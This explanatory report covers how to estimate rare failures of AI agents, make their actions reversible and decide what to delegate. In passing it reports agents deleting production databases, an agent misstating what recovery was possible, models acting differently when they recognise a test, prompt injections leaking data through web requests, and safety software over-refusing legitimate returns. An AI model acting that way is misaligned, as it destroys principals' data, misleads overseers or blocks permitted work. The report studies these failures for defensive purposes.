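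Yang and colleagues limit the problem by training the altered model to fail more often while penalising large departures from the original. They tested more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. In the setting where they could best check their estimates, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than 1 in 10 million. Those events were outcomes such as particular tokens appearing in the output, and the two models were tiny by current standards, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters.

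Reichherzer and colleagues use the effects of safety training to estimate how often a trained model still fails. They compare the model's token probabilities before and after training that made a failure rarer, then push the probabilities in the opposite direction until the failure is common. They measure the failure rate at that point, use the sampled failures to estimate how fast the rate changes, and extrapolate back to the trained model. In their main example, a model writes code to compare two secret tokens and fails when it writes an ordinary equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret.

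They made 41 estimates, and 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. They could estimate rates as low as about 1 in 100,000 from around 1,000 labelled runs, while direct measurement can take hundreds of thousands of runs. When the model wrote longer functions that could fail in several ways, extrapolating avoided some large errors that reweighting produced.

This is probably the most useful of these results for anyone who delegates coding. But most businesses rent a model through an API, which doesn't give them the weights or the full token probabilities, so they would have to rely on the developer to run such tests and publish the results.

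### Training a model to have predictable failures

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the straight-line forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, counting a response as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example it was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

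They say a forecast can be too low if the true curve bends away from the line beyond the last test score, or if the deployment contains a rare and dangerous kind of input missing from the test set. No forecaster can fix the second problem if a model's scores on common inputs carry no information about its scores on rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model instead.

One training method repeatedly splits a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. It forecasts the worst deployment scores from the test set and trains the model to reduce the forecast's error. However, a model could become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. Training without a safeguard against this reduced the squared error from 2.9 to 0.33 but raised the highest probability of a failure from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore allows a score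 to influence training only when doing so would lower that score.

They tested it in two main settings. In one, the password game, a small language model is given a secret password and told never to reveal it, and each prompt is an attempt to extract it. About 0.3% of the prompts were especially strong attacks, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for ordinary safety training on the same prompts.

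The other setting was a gridworld, a simulated map on which an agent moves from square to square towards a goal. About 0.15% of the maps contained many traps. Here the new training method cut the squared error by a factor of 14, but training the agent only to perform better cut it by a factor of 15. The new method did better only after the researchers applied a statistical correction to both forecasts, which raised its factor to 52 and the other's to 26. Because these are squared errors, a factor of 60 means the typical error fell about eightfold, and a factor of 14 means it fell about fourfold.

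On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training cut the squared error by a factor of only 3.2. Schwarzer and Niekum also acknowledge that training against a risk score can make the score less meaningful. Their password score depends only on the first token of the reply, so a model could learn to leak the password later. They checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from a larger model. That model leaked the password in 388 of them before training and in none afterwards.

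### When the tests differ from the work

All of these methods can fail when the tests leave something out. Suppose one task in 10,000 contains a trap on which an agent fails half the time, and the agent never fails on anything else. A random sample of 1,000 tasks has a 90% chance of containing no trap. A deployment of 100,000 tasks will contain about ten, and the agent will fail on about five of them.

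The 3/n rule still gives a correct bound in this case, because the true failure rate of 1 in 20,000 is well below the rule's upper limit of 0.3% after 1,000 clean tests. A line fitted to the scores on ordinary tasks may forecast almost no failures, because the trap doesn't affect those scores. Importance sampling also misses the trap if the tester runs it only on the sampled tasks. The newer methods give more precise estimates from the same number of tests by making assumptions about what the tests missed, and those assumptions can be wrong.

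Even the 3/n rule doesn't hold when the test tasks come from a different source than the real ones. The PocketOS agent could have run 300,000 times without a failure in a test environment that lacked the stray credential it found. Attackers make this worse by looking for inputs the tester didn't think of. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that such shifts, deliberate or not, can make catastrophic failures much more common.

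Simply rewording a request can also raise the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the worst rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 from less than one in a million to 19%.

Principals can reduce the mismatch by drawing test tasks from their own records, as Jones and colleagues suggest. They can also train with the mismatch if they have samples of it. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew the password game's test prompts only from the mildest type of attack, the squared error of the plain forecast more than quadrupled. Training with the same mismatch cut the error by about as much as before. But this requires examples of the real work in advance, and old records don't cover new tools or future attacks.

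A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use test results to decide whether a model is safe to release, so this could affect deployments at several companies. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of six open models. For every model, the classifier distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. OpenAI writes that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

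Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five had a "compliance gap" above 1%, meaning a difference in how often they complied with requests depending on the situation they believed they were in. It also cites work finding that models behave much the same whether or not they mention being tested.

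This is reassuring about average behaviour but not about rare failures. If a model never failed in tests but failed once in 1,000 real tasks, the gap would be only 0.1 percentage points, yet its real failure rate would be 100 times a target of 1 in 100,000. More tests would not reveal the difference, because the model would pass those too. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists possible remedies, such as making tests more like real use and keeping information about tests out of the training data.

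### How little of the evidence concerns agents

None of these experiments involved an agent doing long tasks with real tools. Jones and colleagues forecast "misaligned actions", but the models chose them in multiple-choice questions. Angell and colleagues tested single answers from models that don't reason before responding. Yang and colleagues motivate their work with the example of an agent that deletes a production database, but their tests use short texts. Reichherzer and colleagues' models wrote code but didn't run it against anyone's systems. The only agent that took a series of actions was in Schwarzer and Niekum's gridworld.

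Extending the methods to real agents will be hard. An agent's task can run to many thousands of tokens, which makes importance-sampling weights less stable. The tester also needs realistic stand-ins for the databases, websites and people that the agent deals with. An agent altered to fail often would have to run in strict isolation. Schwarzer and Niekum avoid altering agents this way, partly because causing severe failures on purpose may be dangerous even in a test.

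Extrapolation requires a score for how close the agent came to disaster, and many agent failures have no obvious one. A tester could save the agent's state just before a risky decision, rerun the agent from that state many times, and record how often it issues a destructive command. This would take less compute than repeating the whole task, but it covers only the decisions the tester already knows are risky.

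For now, most principals have little evidence about rare failures except a count of trials without a serious failure. A company whose agents have taken 3,000 representative irreversible actions without a serious failure can claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If its agents take 29,000 such actions a year, that limit would still allow up to 29 serious failures.

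## Which actions can be undone, and how to make more of them so

A principal who can't show that serious failures are rare can still make more of them repairable. Recovery reduces the loss that remains after a failure without making failures less frequent, so it helps even when nobody knows how often they happen.

Whether an agent's action can be undone depends on the type of action, its arguments (the details passed along with the command), the environment, and who has the power to restore what was changed. Suppose an agent deletes a file. If the command moves the file to a trash folder, the user can drag it back, but many systems have an option that skips the trash. Even then, a storage service that keeps old versions may still have a copy. If only an administrator can open those versions, the user has to find the administrator and wait.

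*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) found large differences in how well even closing a browser tab can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi entered a draft into a web form, closed the tab and restored it. Chromium and Firefox brought back unsaved text in a plain text box, but Safari returned the box empty. None of the three recovered unsaved text in a rich text editor, which allows formatting. All three recovered the draft when the page itself had saved every edit to the browser's storage.

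### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes, R0 to R4. An action belongs in R1, the class for exact restoration, only if somebody has saved the complete prior state, the principal can write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. A log of old values may meet only the first condition.

| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested policy | Tools in the registry |
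|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0: no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Reading a file | Act freely | 333 |
| R1: restorable | The principal can restore the exact prior state | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify | 31 |
| R2: compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable state at a known, limited cost | Booking a room with a fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or spend from an approved budget | 18 |
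| R3: hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Removing a colleague's access to a system | Ask every time | 39 |
| R4: irreversible | Nobody can recall the action or compensate for it | Emailing a customer list to a stranger | Never without explicit approval | 115 |

The PocketOS deletion would be R3 at best, because only the hosting company could reach the surviving copy.

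The classes measure recoverability, not harm. A thank-you email is R4 but almost never matters, while a cancellable order for the wrong machinery is R2 but could tie up a small firm's cash for weeks.

Each tool starts in the class that matches its broadest effect. Rules about the arguments can lower the class for a specific safe form of the call, but they have to describe that form precisely. For example, a database query that begins with SELECT usually only reads data, but it can also call a function that changes something. An unknown tool counts as R4 unless a trusted label gives a reason to rate it lower.

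The last column of the table comes from a registry of 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Waghmare and Sufi rated 115 of the tools R4, or 57% of the 203 that change anything. The share of agents' changes that are irreversible could differ from this, because agents call some tools far more often than others. Anthropic's figure for all tool calls was only 0.8%.

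MCP already lets a tool's maker label it as read-only or destructive. When Waghmare and Sufi translated those labels into their classes, the results matched the registry for 363 of the 481 tools they could compare. The labels cannot express compensation, so if the registry is right, the translation misclassified all 13 R2 tools in the comparison.

### How far to trust the ratings

The registry may well be wrong in places. When Sufi rated 148 of the tools again with an AI's help, only 75 of the new ratings (50.7%) matched the old ones. In 67 of the 73 disagreements, the new rating was stricter. The sample included all 31 of the registry's R1 tools, but Sufi rated only two tools R1 the second time. Part of the disagreement came from different assumptions about whether an outsider might see a change and who could reverse it.

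This was a poor test of the registry, since Sufi is a coauthor and approved most of the ratings in batches after the AI had proposed them. But the R1 result suggests that principals should be especially suspicious of claims that an action is exactly restorable. They can check such a claim by carrying out the action on test data and then trying to restore the original data.

Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, to see which actions their rules would have held for approval. Some runs included a prompt injection. For 29 successful attacks, the researchers could identify the action that carried out the attack. Their rules would have held all 29 actions, while a simple rule based on whether a tool reads or writes would have held 18. On 1,209 ordinary runs, the two approaches would have produced almost the same number of approval requests,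 1,904 and 1,895.

All 11 extra catches depend on how the rules treat web requests. An agent that has read private data can leak it by fetching a web page, for example with the data in the page's address. The new rules treat such a request as a possible leak. Treating it as an ordinary read brought the count back down to 18. A cruder version that put every web visit in R4 also caught all 29, with only seven more approval requests. So the benefit seems to come from recognising that a web request can send data out, and hardly at all from having five classes. The sample is also small enough that, even if the 29 attacks were representative, the 3/n rule would allow a true miss rate as high as about 10%.

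### Other taxonomies, and a graded score

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) classifies actions by their effect on the state of the world. It calls actions idempotent if they leave that state unchanged. Reversible actions have an exact inverse, compensable actions have only an acceptable substitute for one, and irreversible actions have neither. The paper treats the agent's own context separately, since software can always roll it back by cutting text. Its main conclusion is that an agent's flexibility is "bounded by its reversibility". A better model can't unsend an email, so the only way to make changing course easier is to change the tools.

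The two taxonomies classify email differently. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi call an email to an outsider irreversible, because the recipient may already have read it. Each is right about some emails, since a correction can fix a wrong meeting time but can't undo the disclosure of a salary list sent to the wrong person.

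Zhai and colleagues also tested what an agent should do when the user changes the instructions halfway through a task. Their method finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new instructions and has no exact inverse. It then rolls back to just before that action, compensates for it, and continues. With the model DeepSeek-V3, the results scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality, against 3.17 for undoing everything and starting again, a difference that could be due to chance. The method discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 for starting again. However, the tools were simulated, and compensating for an action can fail in practice, for example when an airline refuses a refund.

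*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) replaces classes with a score from 0 to 1. A person writes down how each tool's effects could be reversed. Before a tool call goes ahead, software searches those notes for a sequence of steps that would undo it. A step that restores the prior state exactly scores close to 1, a step that leaves a loss such as a cancellation fee scores less, and an effect that nothing can reverse scores 0. The call gets the score of the lowest-scoring step in the sequence, and the software refuses it if that score is below 0.80.

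They tested this with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. The average task score improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. Airline scores rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for four of the six models, but retail scores fell for five of the six, probably because the software kept refusing returns and exchanges that customers may have legitimately wanted. In a separate airline test, a version that refused nearly every change did about as well as the full version, so the full version may add little beyond plain caution. The results don't measure how much harm the software prevented, because nobody labelled which of the refused actions would have done damage.

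The idea is older than language-model agents. In classical planning, as Kang and colleagues recount, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions leads back to the starting state. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, took this up because they wanted robots that a person didn't have to reset after every attempt. In 2017 Eysenbach and colleagues trained a second policy to return the system to its start, and used it to avoid states the system probably couldn't leave. Krakovna and colleagues later penalised agents for side effects that made other states unreachable. A company's agent can't practise recalling an email the way a simulated robot can practise returning to its start thousands of times.

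### Drafts, delays and backups

The simplest change to a tool is to let the agent prepare an action without completing it. An agent can save an email as a draft, or list the branches that a deletion would remove. Many command-line tools offer a dry run, which reports what a command would do. The user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" might have stopped the deletion if they had seen such a list first. But a preview can go out of date if the data changes before the real command runs.

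*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes a security system that first tries each proposed response on a simulated copy of the network. The simulation could show, for example, that isolating a certain machine would cut off the company's only DNS server, which computers need to find each other by name. The agent must also supply a script to reverse each action, and a person must approve anything irreversible. The paper reports no tests of these scripts, and an untested script may fail when someone needs it.

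Delay can help even with actions that have no inverse. Some email services hold each message for a few seconds so that the sender can cancel it, and Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion. But a delay only helps if somebody notices the mistake before it ends. Delay is also a drawback when the action is urgent, such as locking out an intruder.

Soft deletion marks a record as deleted and hides it but keeps the data for a fixed period. If an agent can soft-delete records but has no permission to purge them, it can't permanently destroy them through that tool, even if it misreads its task. A person can separately handle deletions that must be permanent, such as when a customer has a legal right to erasure.

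Soft deletion doesn't help when an agent overwrites good data with bad data. For that, the company needs backups that the agent's credentials can't reach. A separate account should own them, preferably at another site, with a setting that stops anyone from deleting them before a certain date. How often the company makes backups and how long it keeps them also matter. With nightly backups, it can lose up to a day's work. If it keeps them for 30 days and discovers a corrupted table 40 days after the damage, every remaining copy contains the corruption. Somebody should also practise restoring from the backups and not rely on the agent's account of what is possible, since the Replit agent's account was wrong.

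When an action can't be made reversible, staged release can limit how much of it happens before someone checks. An agent that has to email 10,000 customers could send the first 100 and wait an hour. If the price in the email is wrong, 100 customers have seen it instead of 10,000. This works well for errors that affect everyone, but an error that affects one customer in 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of appearing in the first 100 emails.

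### Compensating actions

Many tasks involve actions in several companies' systems, and no single backup covers them all. In 1987 the database researchers Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed the saga, which pairs each step with a compensating action. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this to agents. In its example, an agent books a flight from San Francisco to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a second hotel, and a flight home. If the train booking fails, the system cancels the Berlin hotel and then the flight, working backwards through the completed steps.

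The system can do this only if it has kept the right records, because a language model may lose track of details over a long task. Chang and Geng store confirmation numbers, cancellation policies and deadlines, prices, and which bookings depend on which others, all outside the model's context.

Compensation can fail, for instance because a cancellation deadline has passed. If each cancellation independently has a 98% chance of working, the chance that four all work is only about 92%. Chang and Geng's experiments don't show how reliable compensation is, because they test planning, such as rescheduling a family's Thanksgiving dinner after a delayed flight, and involve no real cancellations.

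Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested recovery in *STRATUS*, using agents that repair faults in cloud systems. Before each repair attempt, STRATUS records the cloud system's current state. An agent then runs up to 20 commands, and STRATUS calculates a severity score from the number of alerts, broken service guarantees and unhealthy machines. If the score has risen, STRATUS reverses the commands, starting with the most recent. Otherwise, it keeps the changes. In one example, an agent installs a faulty software image and severity rises from 15 to 30, so STRATUS undoes the installation and severity returns to 15.

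Every command therefore needs an undo. STRATUS refuses commands that can't be undone, or replaces them with recoverable ones. For instance, when an agent tries to delete a file, the system moves the file to a backup volume instead.

STRATUS solved nine of the 13 repair problems in a benchmark. A version that retried without undoing its failed attempts solved three, and one that made only one attempt solved two. Undo apparently made the agents more effective as well as safer, because a failed repair tended to leave the system harder to fix. The test was small and used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of the field, ranks this test below evidence from live systems, but notes that every report from a live system comes from the operator that built the agent.

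Even a perfect undo would not reverse harm done during an attempt. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, an agent takes a service offline to upgrade it, and severity rises from 15 to 22 before falling to 11. A customer who tries to buy something while it is offline may go elsewhere. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that perfect undo is hard when a change involves outside systems.

### Holding effects until the task succeeds

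*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) holds irreversible actions back until the rest of the task has succeeded, whereas a compensating action comes after the damage. The software sits between the agent and its tools and handles each action according to its type.

Suppose an agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a car, and then emails a confirmation. The software makes the reservations immediately because it can cancel them, but it holds the email and tells the agent that the message is queued. Once all the steps have finished, it closes the transaction to further additions. Another agent may be changing the same bookings, so the software waits until no earlier work on them can still arrive, and then sends the email. If the flight booking fails, it discards the email and cancels the other reservations.

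Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with 500 emails that should not have gone out, for example because a step had failed or timed out, or because the data had changed in the meantime.

| Method | Invalid emails that went out, of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensating actions | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and retrying | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email misclassified | 300 |

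Atomix also delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. Compensation did badly because an email can't be unsent, and checkpoints did badly because retries sent some emails again. Two older methods that also hold actions back let through none of the emails that should have been stopped, once the researchers had set them up specifically for email. This suggests holding actions back matters more than the particular software used.

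The last row of the table may matter most to a principal, because Atomix can't protect anything until somebody has classified every tool correctly. It also can't protect against calls that bypass it. If a task contains two irreversible actions, such as payments to two suppliers, Atomix has to release one before the other, and the second can fail after the first has gone through.

Atomix also doesn't check whether an action is a good idea. It discards the confirmation email if a flight booking fails, but if an agent books a trip that nobody wanted, the email goes out as normal. Atomix does allow a check by a person or another program before release, and a principal should probably use one for irreversible actions.

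### A database migration, from backup to rollback

A migration is a planned change to how a database stores its records. Suppose a clinic asks an agent to convert the phone numbers of 40,000 patients to international format.

The day before, a backup program copies the database to a server that the agent can't reach. A technician confirms that the copy works by restoring it to a spare machine, and the agent rehearses the conversion there. Staff check 20 converted records and find nothing wrong.

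At 2 a.m. the backup program makes a fresh copy, and the agent converts the real database in a single transaction, a group of changes that the database applies together or not at all. The transaction replaces each number and writes the patient's ID, the old number and the new number to a separate table. Once the transaction commits, the database's own rollback command can't undo it. Waghmare and Sufi confirmed this for one common database tool, which committed every update before returning a result, so a later rollback had nothing to cancel.

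At 10 a.m. a receptionist notices that the conversion has removed the extensions from 1,200 office numbers. These numbers are in 3% of the records, so a sample of 20 records had a 54% chance of containing none of them. By now, staff have corrected 30 of the numbers by hand and registered 85 new patients.

Restoring the 2 a.m. backup would erase the 30 corrections and the 85 new patients. A conditional reversal is better because it puts back a patient's old number only if the current number is still the one the agent wrote. That restores 39,970 numbers, skips the 30 that staff corrected, and leaves the new patients in place, though somebody has to convert their numbers to the old format. Waghmare and Sufi tested such reversals on a small test database. The reversals restored the right values, preserved later edits to other records, and changed nothing when someone had edited the same record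 since.

The clinic could have made the change easier to undo by writing the new numbers to a second column and keeping the old column for a month. Deleting the old column would then be the only destructive step, and it would come after staff had time to find the fault.

### What a rollback leaves behind

Suppose the clinic's phone system had also made its morning reminder calls. Because the extensions were missing, 12 calls reached an office switchboard and played the details of a medical appointment to whoever answered. The reversal corrects the 12 numbers, but it can't undo what a patient's colleagues heard. A leaked password is a partial exception, because the principal can change it so that the old one no longer works. The only way to protect medical details is to stop them from going out, which here would have meant pausing the calls until staff had checked the migration.

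Restoring a saved copy can also destroy legitimate work. In one experiment, Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, and a second writer then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the original file erased the second writer's change every time. A merge that compared all three versions removed the agent's edit and kept the second writer's. When both edits were on the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

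In their other tests, undoing an agent's action removed someone else's work. In Git, which records successive versions of code, a common undo command removes the most recent commit, or saved change. When a colleague had committed after the agent, the command removed the colleague's commit from the project's history and left the agent's in place. In a database, an agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and undoing the agent's action deleted both the table and the row. The database then matched its original state, so an automatic check against that state would have passed. A simple guard prevented both errors by refusing to undo anything if the data had changed since the agent's action.

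*DART* (2026) similarly argues that when an agent's later steps build on earlier ones, recovery requires both saved checkpoints and a rule for deciding which of them the system can return to without disturbing completed work. When several agents share files and databases, cancelling one agent's task must not undo another's. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes that every task carry an identifier into each system it touches, so that software can find and reverse only that task's changes. How much of a long task to cancel at once, and when to let the agent repair its own partial work instead, are still open questions.

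Restoring an agent to an earlier state is much easier than undoing its effects on the world, and people can mistake one for the other. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that deleting messages from an agent's conversation doesn't undo the files it has written or the requests it has sent. The agent might then behave as if it had never sent an email that the recipient still has. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores the agent's context and its working environment together. The system also keeps some information from the abandoned attempt, since an agent that has forgotten a mistake may well repeat it.

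A restored agent may also repeat actions that already succeeded. Suppose an agent pays a supplier $5,000, then crashes and is restored to a point before the payment. It pays again, with a slightly different description. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that the receiving server may treat such a request as new. One remedy it reviews, ACRFence, logs irreversible effects and checks the log after every restore, but it can log only the effects that somebody has identified as irreversible.

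## Deciding which tasks to delegate and on what terms

Better recovery also changes which tasks are worth delegating. As a basic rule, a principal should delegate a task when doing so saves more than it adds in expected residual loss and the worst loss stays within a separate limit.

### The cost rule and the worst-loss limit

The added loss per case from delegating is (a − h) × L × (1 − r). Here a is the agent's error rate, h is the person's, L is the loss from an error before any recovery, and r is the share of that loss that is recovered.

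Suppose an agent makes a serious error in 0.10% of cases and a person in 0.05%. Each error costs $1 million, and delegation saves $200 a case. If none of the loss can be recovered, delegation adds an average loss of 0.0005 × $1,000,000 = $500 a case, so the person should keep the task. If 90% can be recovered, the added loss falls to $50, and delegation leaves the principal $150 a case better off on average. Delegation breaks even when 60% of the loss can be recovered.

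This assumes that recovery works equally well for both. If a person usually notices a mistake within minutes, but nobody notices the agent's mistakes until the backups have expired, recovery might return 90% of the person's losses and none of the agent's. The added loss would then be $950.

Recovery also reduces how much the principal needs to know about the agent. With 90% recovery, delegation pays as long as the agent's error rate is below 0.25%, which 1,200 clean trials would show by the 3/n rule. Without recovery the rate has to be below 0.07%, which takes about 4,300. (An agent with a true error rate of 0.10% has only a 30% chance of getting through even 1,200 trials without an error, so a good agent may need a longer test.)

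The worst-loss limit can still rule out delegation. Suppose the company could survive losing $500,000 but not much more. A single error now costs $100,000, which is within the limit. But the agent handles 40 cases a day, and staff check its work each evening. If a supplier changes a file format and the agent mishandles every case that day, the company loses $4 million. The person should therefore keep the task, even though delegation would save money on average, or the company could let the agent handle only five cases between checks, which caps the loss at $500,000. The second option is worthwhile if the extra checks cost less than $150 a case.

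An average recovery rate can also hide losses above the limit. If recovery returns everything nine times out of ten and nothing the other time, the average is still 90%, but one error can cost the full $1 million. That loss would exceed the limit whether a person or the agent did the work, so the company would need insurance or a safer process.

The limit should depend on how large a loss the principal can survive, and a percentile such as value at risk is not a substitute for that test. The limit should also cover losses to other people, such as the company's customers.

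### The value of waiting

Sometimes it is better for neither the agent nor a person to act yet. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) independently showed that waiting has extra value when a choice is irreversible and information will improve, even for someone who cares only about average results. Arrow and Fisher called this extra value "quasi-option value".

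Suppose an agent proposes deleting an old archive that costs $10,000 a year to store. The company needs to consider only the next two years. There is a 20% chance that a court will demand the archive in the second year, and failing to produce it would cost $80,000. The company will find out by the end of the first year whether the court will demand it.

| Choice | Archive not needed (80%) | Archive needed (20%) | Average gain |
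|---|---|---|---|
| Delete now | $20,000 | −$60,000 | $4,000 |
| Keep for both years | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Wait a year, then decide | $10,000 | $0 | $8,000 |

If the company compares only deleting the archive now with keeping it for both years, it will delete it. But waiting is worth twice as much, because the company can still delete the archive after learning that nobody needs it. Henry similarly argues that replacing uncertain outcomes with their averages makes people choose irreversible options too often.

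Acting immediately is sometimes better than waiting. If storage cost more than about $13,300 a year, the company should delete the archive immediately. The same argument favors acting immediately when waiting is the irreversible choice, as when an intruder is copying customer records.

The example assumes that the company gets the information whether or not it acts. Some information about agents does come this way, such as news of other companies' accidents, but principals learn how an agent handles their own work mostly by using it. A limited trial on reversible tasks lets them learn this while keeping the option to stop. Delegation itself can become hard to reverse if the company dismisses everyone who knows how to do the work.

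### Matching authority to the task

Principals often lack the numbers to apply the cost rule, so they have to judge a task by its properties. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, lists eleven: complexity, criticality (how severe a failure would be), uncertainty, duration, cost, resource requirements, constraints, verifiability, reversibility, contextuality (how much background information the task requires and how sensitive that information is) and subjectivity.

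For irreversible work, verifiability deserves almost as much attention as reversibility. If a company asks an agent to translate a legal notice into a language none of its staff can read and send it to 5,000 customers, nobody can catch an error beforehand or recall the notice afterwards. Tomašev and colleagues would delegate a task only if someone can verify the result precisely, and they recommend splitting other tasks until each part can be checked. For example, a company could split the job of paying suppliers by having an agent match invoices to orders, software check the totals, and a person make the payments.

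They also want delegation to adapt during the work. The principal should reconsider who does the task after a failed check, an overspent budget or a security alert. If the failed part is reversible, software can reassign it automatically. If it is irreversible and critical, the agent must stop or hand the problem to a person.

An agent's authority would also grow with its reputation. A new agent would work under spending caps and mandatory oversight, while one with a good record would have more freedom. In high-stakes fields such as healthcare, agents would have access only during a task. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could build a reputation by accepting only easy tasks. Even an honest record is weak evidence about rare, severe failures, so it is a poor reason to raise the limit on the worst loss an agent could cause, though it is a reason to give the agent more work of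 the same kind.

This oversight costs money, and Tomašev and colleagues note that it may make an agent more expensive than a person for high-consequence tasks. In the earlier example with 90% recovery, monitoring at $160 a case would cut the saving from $200 to $40, less than the $50 of added loss. Delegation would then pay only if the monitoring prevented at least a tenth of the agent's losses. Tomašev and colleagues have not tested the framework, so it is best used as a checklist.

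### Delegation envelopes

*Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) uses the term "delegation envelope" for the set of actions that an agent may take without asking. An action belongs in the envelope if it is what the principal meant, rests on evidence the principal accepts, follows a permitted method, and falls within the authority the principal has granted.

Software often has to estimate whether an action meets these conditions. Armesto and Kolb therefore let the agent act only when

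Pr(all four conditions hold) ≥ α(R),

where R is the severity of the action and α(R) is the confidence required, which never falls as R rises. If each condition independently has a 99% chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is about 96%. That might be enough for drafting an email but not for making a large payment.

Armesto and Kolb don't say how to choose α, but the cost rule suggests a way. Suppose an action gains G if it meets all the conditions and loses L if it doesn't, while doing nothing gains and loses nothing. On average, acting is then at least as good as doing nothing when the confidence is at least L/(L + G). With a gain of $200, the agent needs 90% confidence to risk $1,800, 99.8% to risk $100,000 and 99.98% to risk $1 million. If the possible loss exceeds the principal's limit, no amount of confidence is enough.

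Nobody can reliably tell 99.98% confidence from 99.8% on a single action, and Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' stated confidence often fails to separate their successes from their failures. For actions with severe consequences, a fixed limit on what the agent may do alone is therefore safer than relying on an estimated probability. In Armesto and Kolb's example, an agent that rebooks business trips can hold a fare and draft a notification without asking, but only if the trip is domestic, the cabin stays the same, and the fare rises by no more than $200. It must ask before it buys a ticket or changes an international trip.

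The envelope also has to cover sequences of actions. A company might let someone draft payments and approve payments, but not do both for the same payment. Similarly, a $200 limit per trip allows $200,000 in extra fares over 1,000 trips unless the company also limits the total.

The paper is conceptual and reports no tests of whether envelopes prevent losses. Armesto and Kolb also stress that an authorised action is only one that the current policy permits, and that the policy may be bad.

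### Autonomy as a design choice

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, though they often give agents more autonomy as they become more capable. For example, developers can have a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a simple one run unattended if it can only do arithmetic. The essay defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role. The table applies these levels to an agent that handles suppliers' invoices.

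| User's role | How the invoices get paid |
|---|---|
| Operator | The user does the work, and the agent helps on request, for instance by finding an order |
| Collaborator | The user and the agent divide the work, and the user can take over any part |
| Consultant | The agent plans and does the work but asks for advice, such as which budget to charge |
| Approver | The agent works alone but needs the user's consent for certain actions, such as payments |
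| Observer | The agent pays the invoices, and the user can only watch or shut it down |

The essay recommends the operator level for high-stakes work that requires expertise, because mistakes there are serious and someone has to be accountable. This is sensible, but a single level is too coarse for a whole agent. An agent could safely read invoices with the user as observer and still need approval for every payment.

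Users seem to draw this distinction themselves. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use the agent OpenClaw for five everyday tasks and rate each one from 1 to 5. Students readily let it search files and plan a schedule. When it emailed a professor, their trust averaged 3.10, the lowest of any task, and their wish to approve the action beforehand averaged 4.65, the highest. Some regretted letting the agent act without a preview even when they considered the result a success, a reaction the researchers call "delegation regret".

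Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and other people can see it. That is plausible, but the evidence comes mostly from a task that involved emailing a professor, and the students may simply have been nervous about that. In the other task they labelled irreversible, the agent only had to choose and check an assignment file, and didn't submit it. Their ratings also measure comfort, which is a poor guide to how much loss an agent could cause.

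### Why aligned values are not the whole test

A principal may still need to set such detailed terms for an agent that shares their values. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, a paper presented at the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) argue that shared values alone don't settle whether to delegate. The decision also depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are and on its reach, meaning which decisions it will face and what options it will have.

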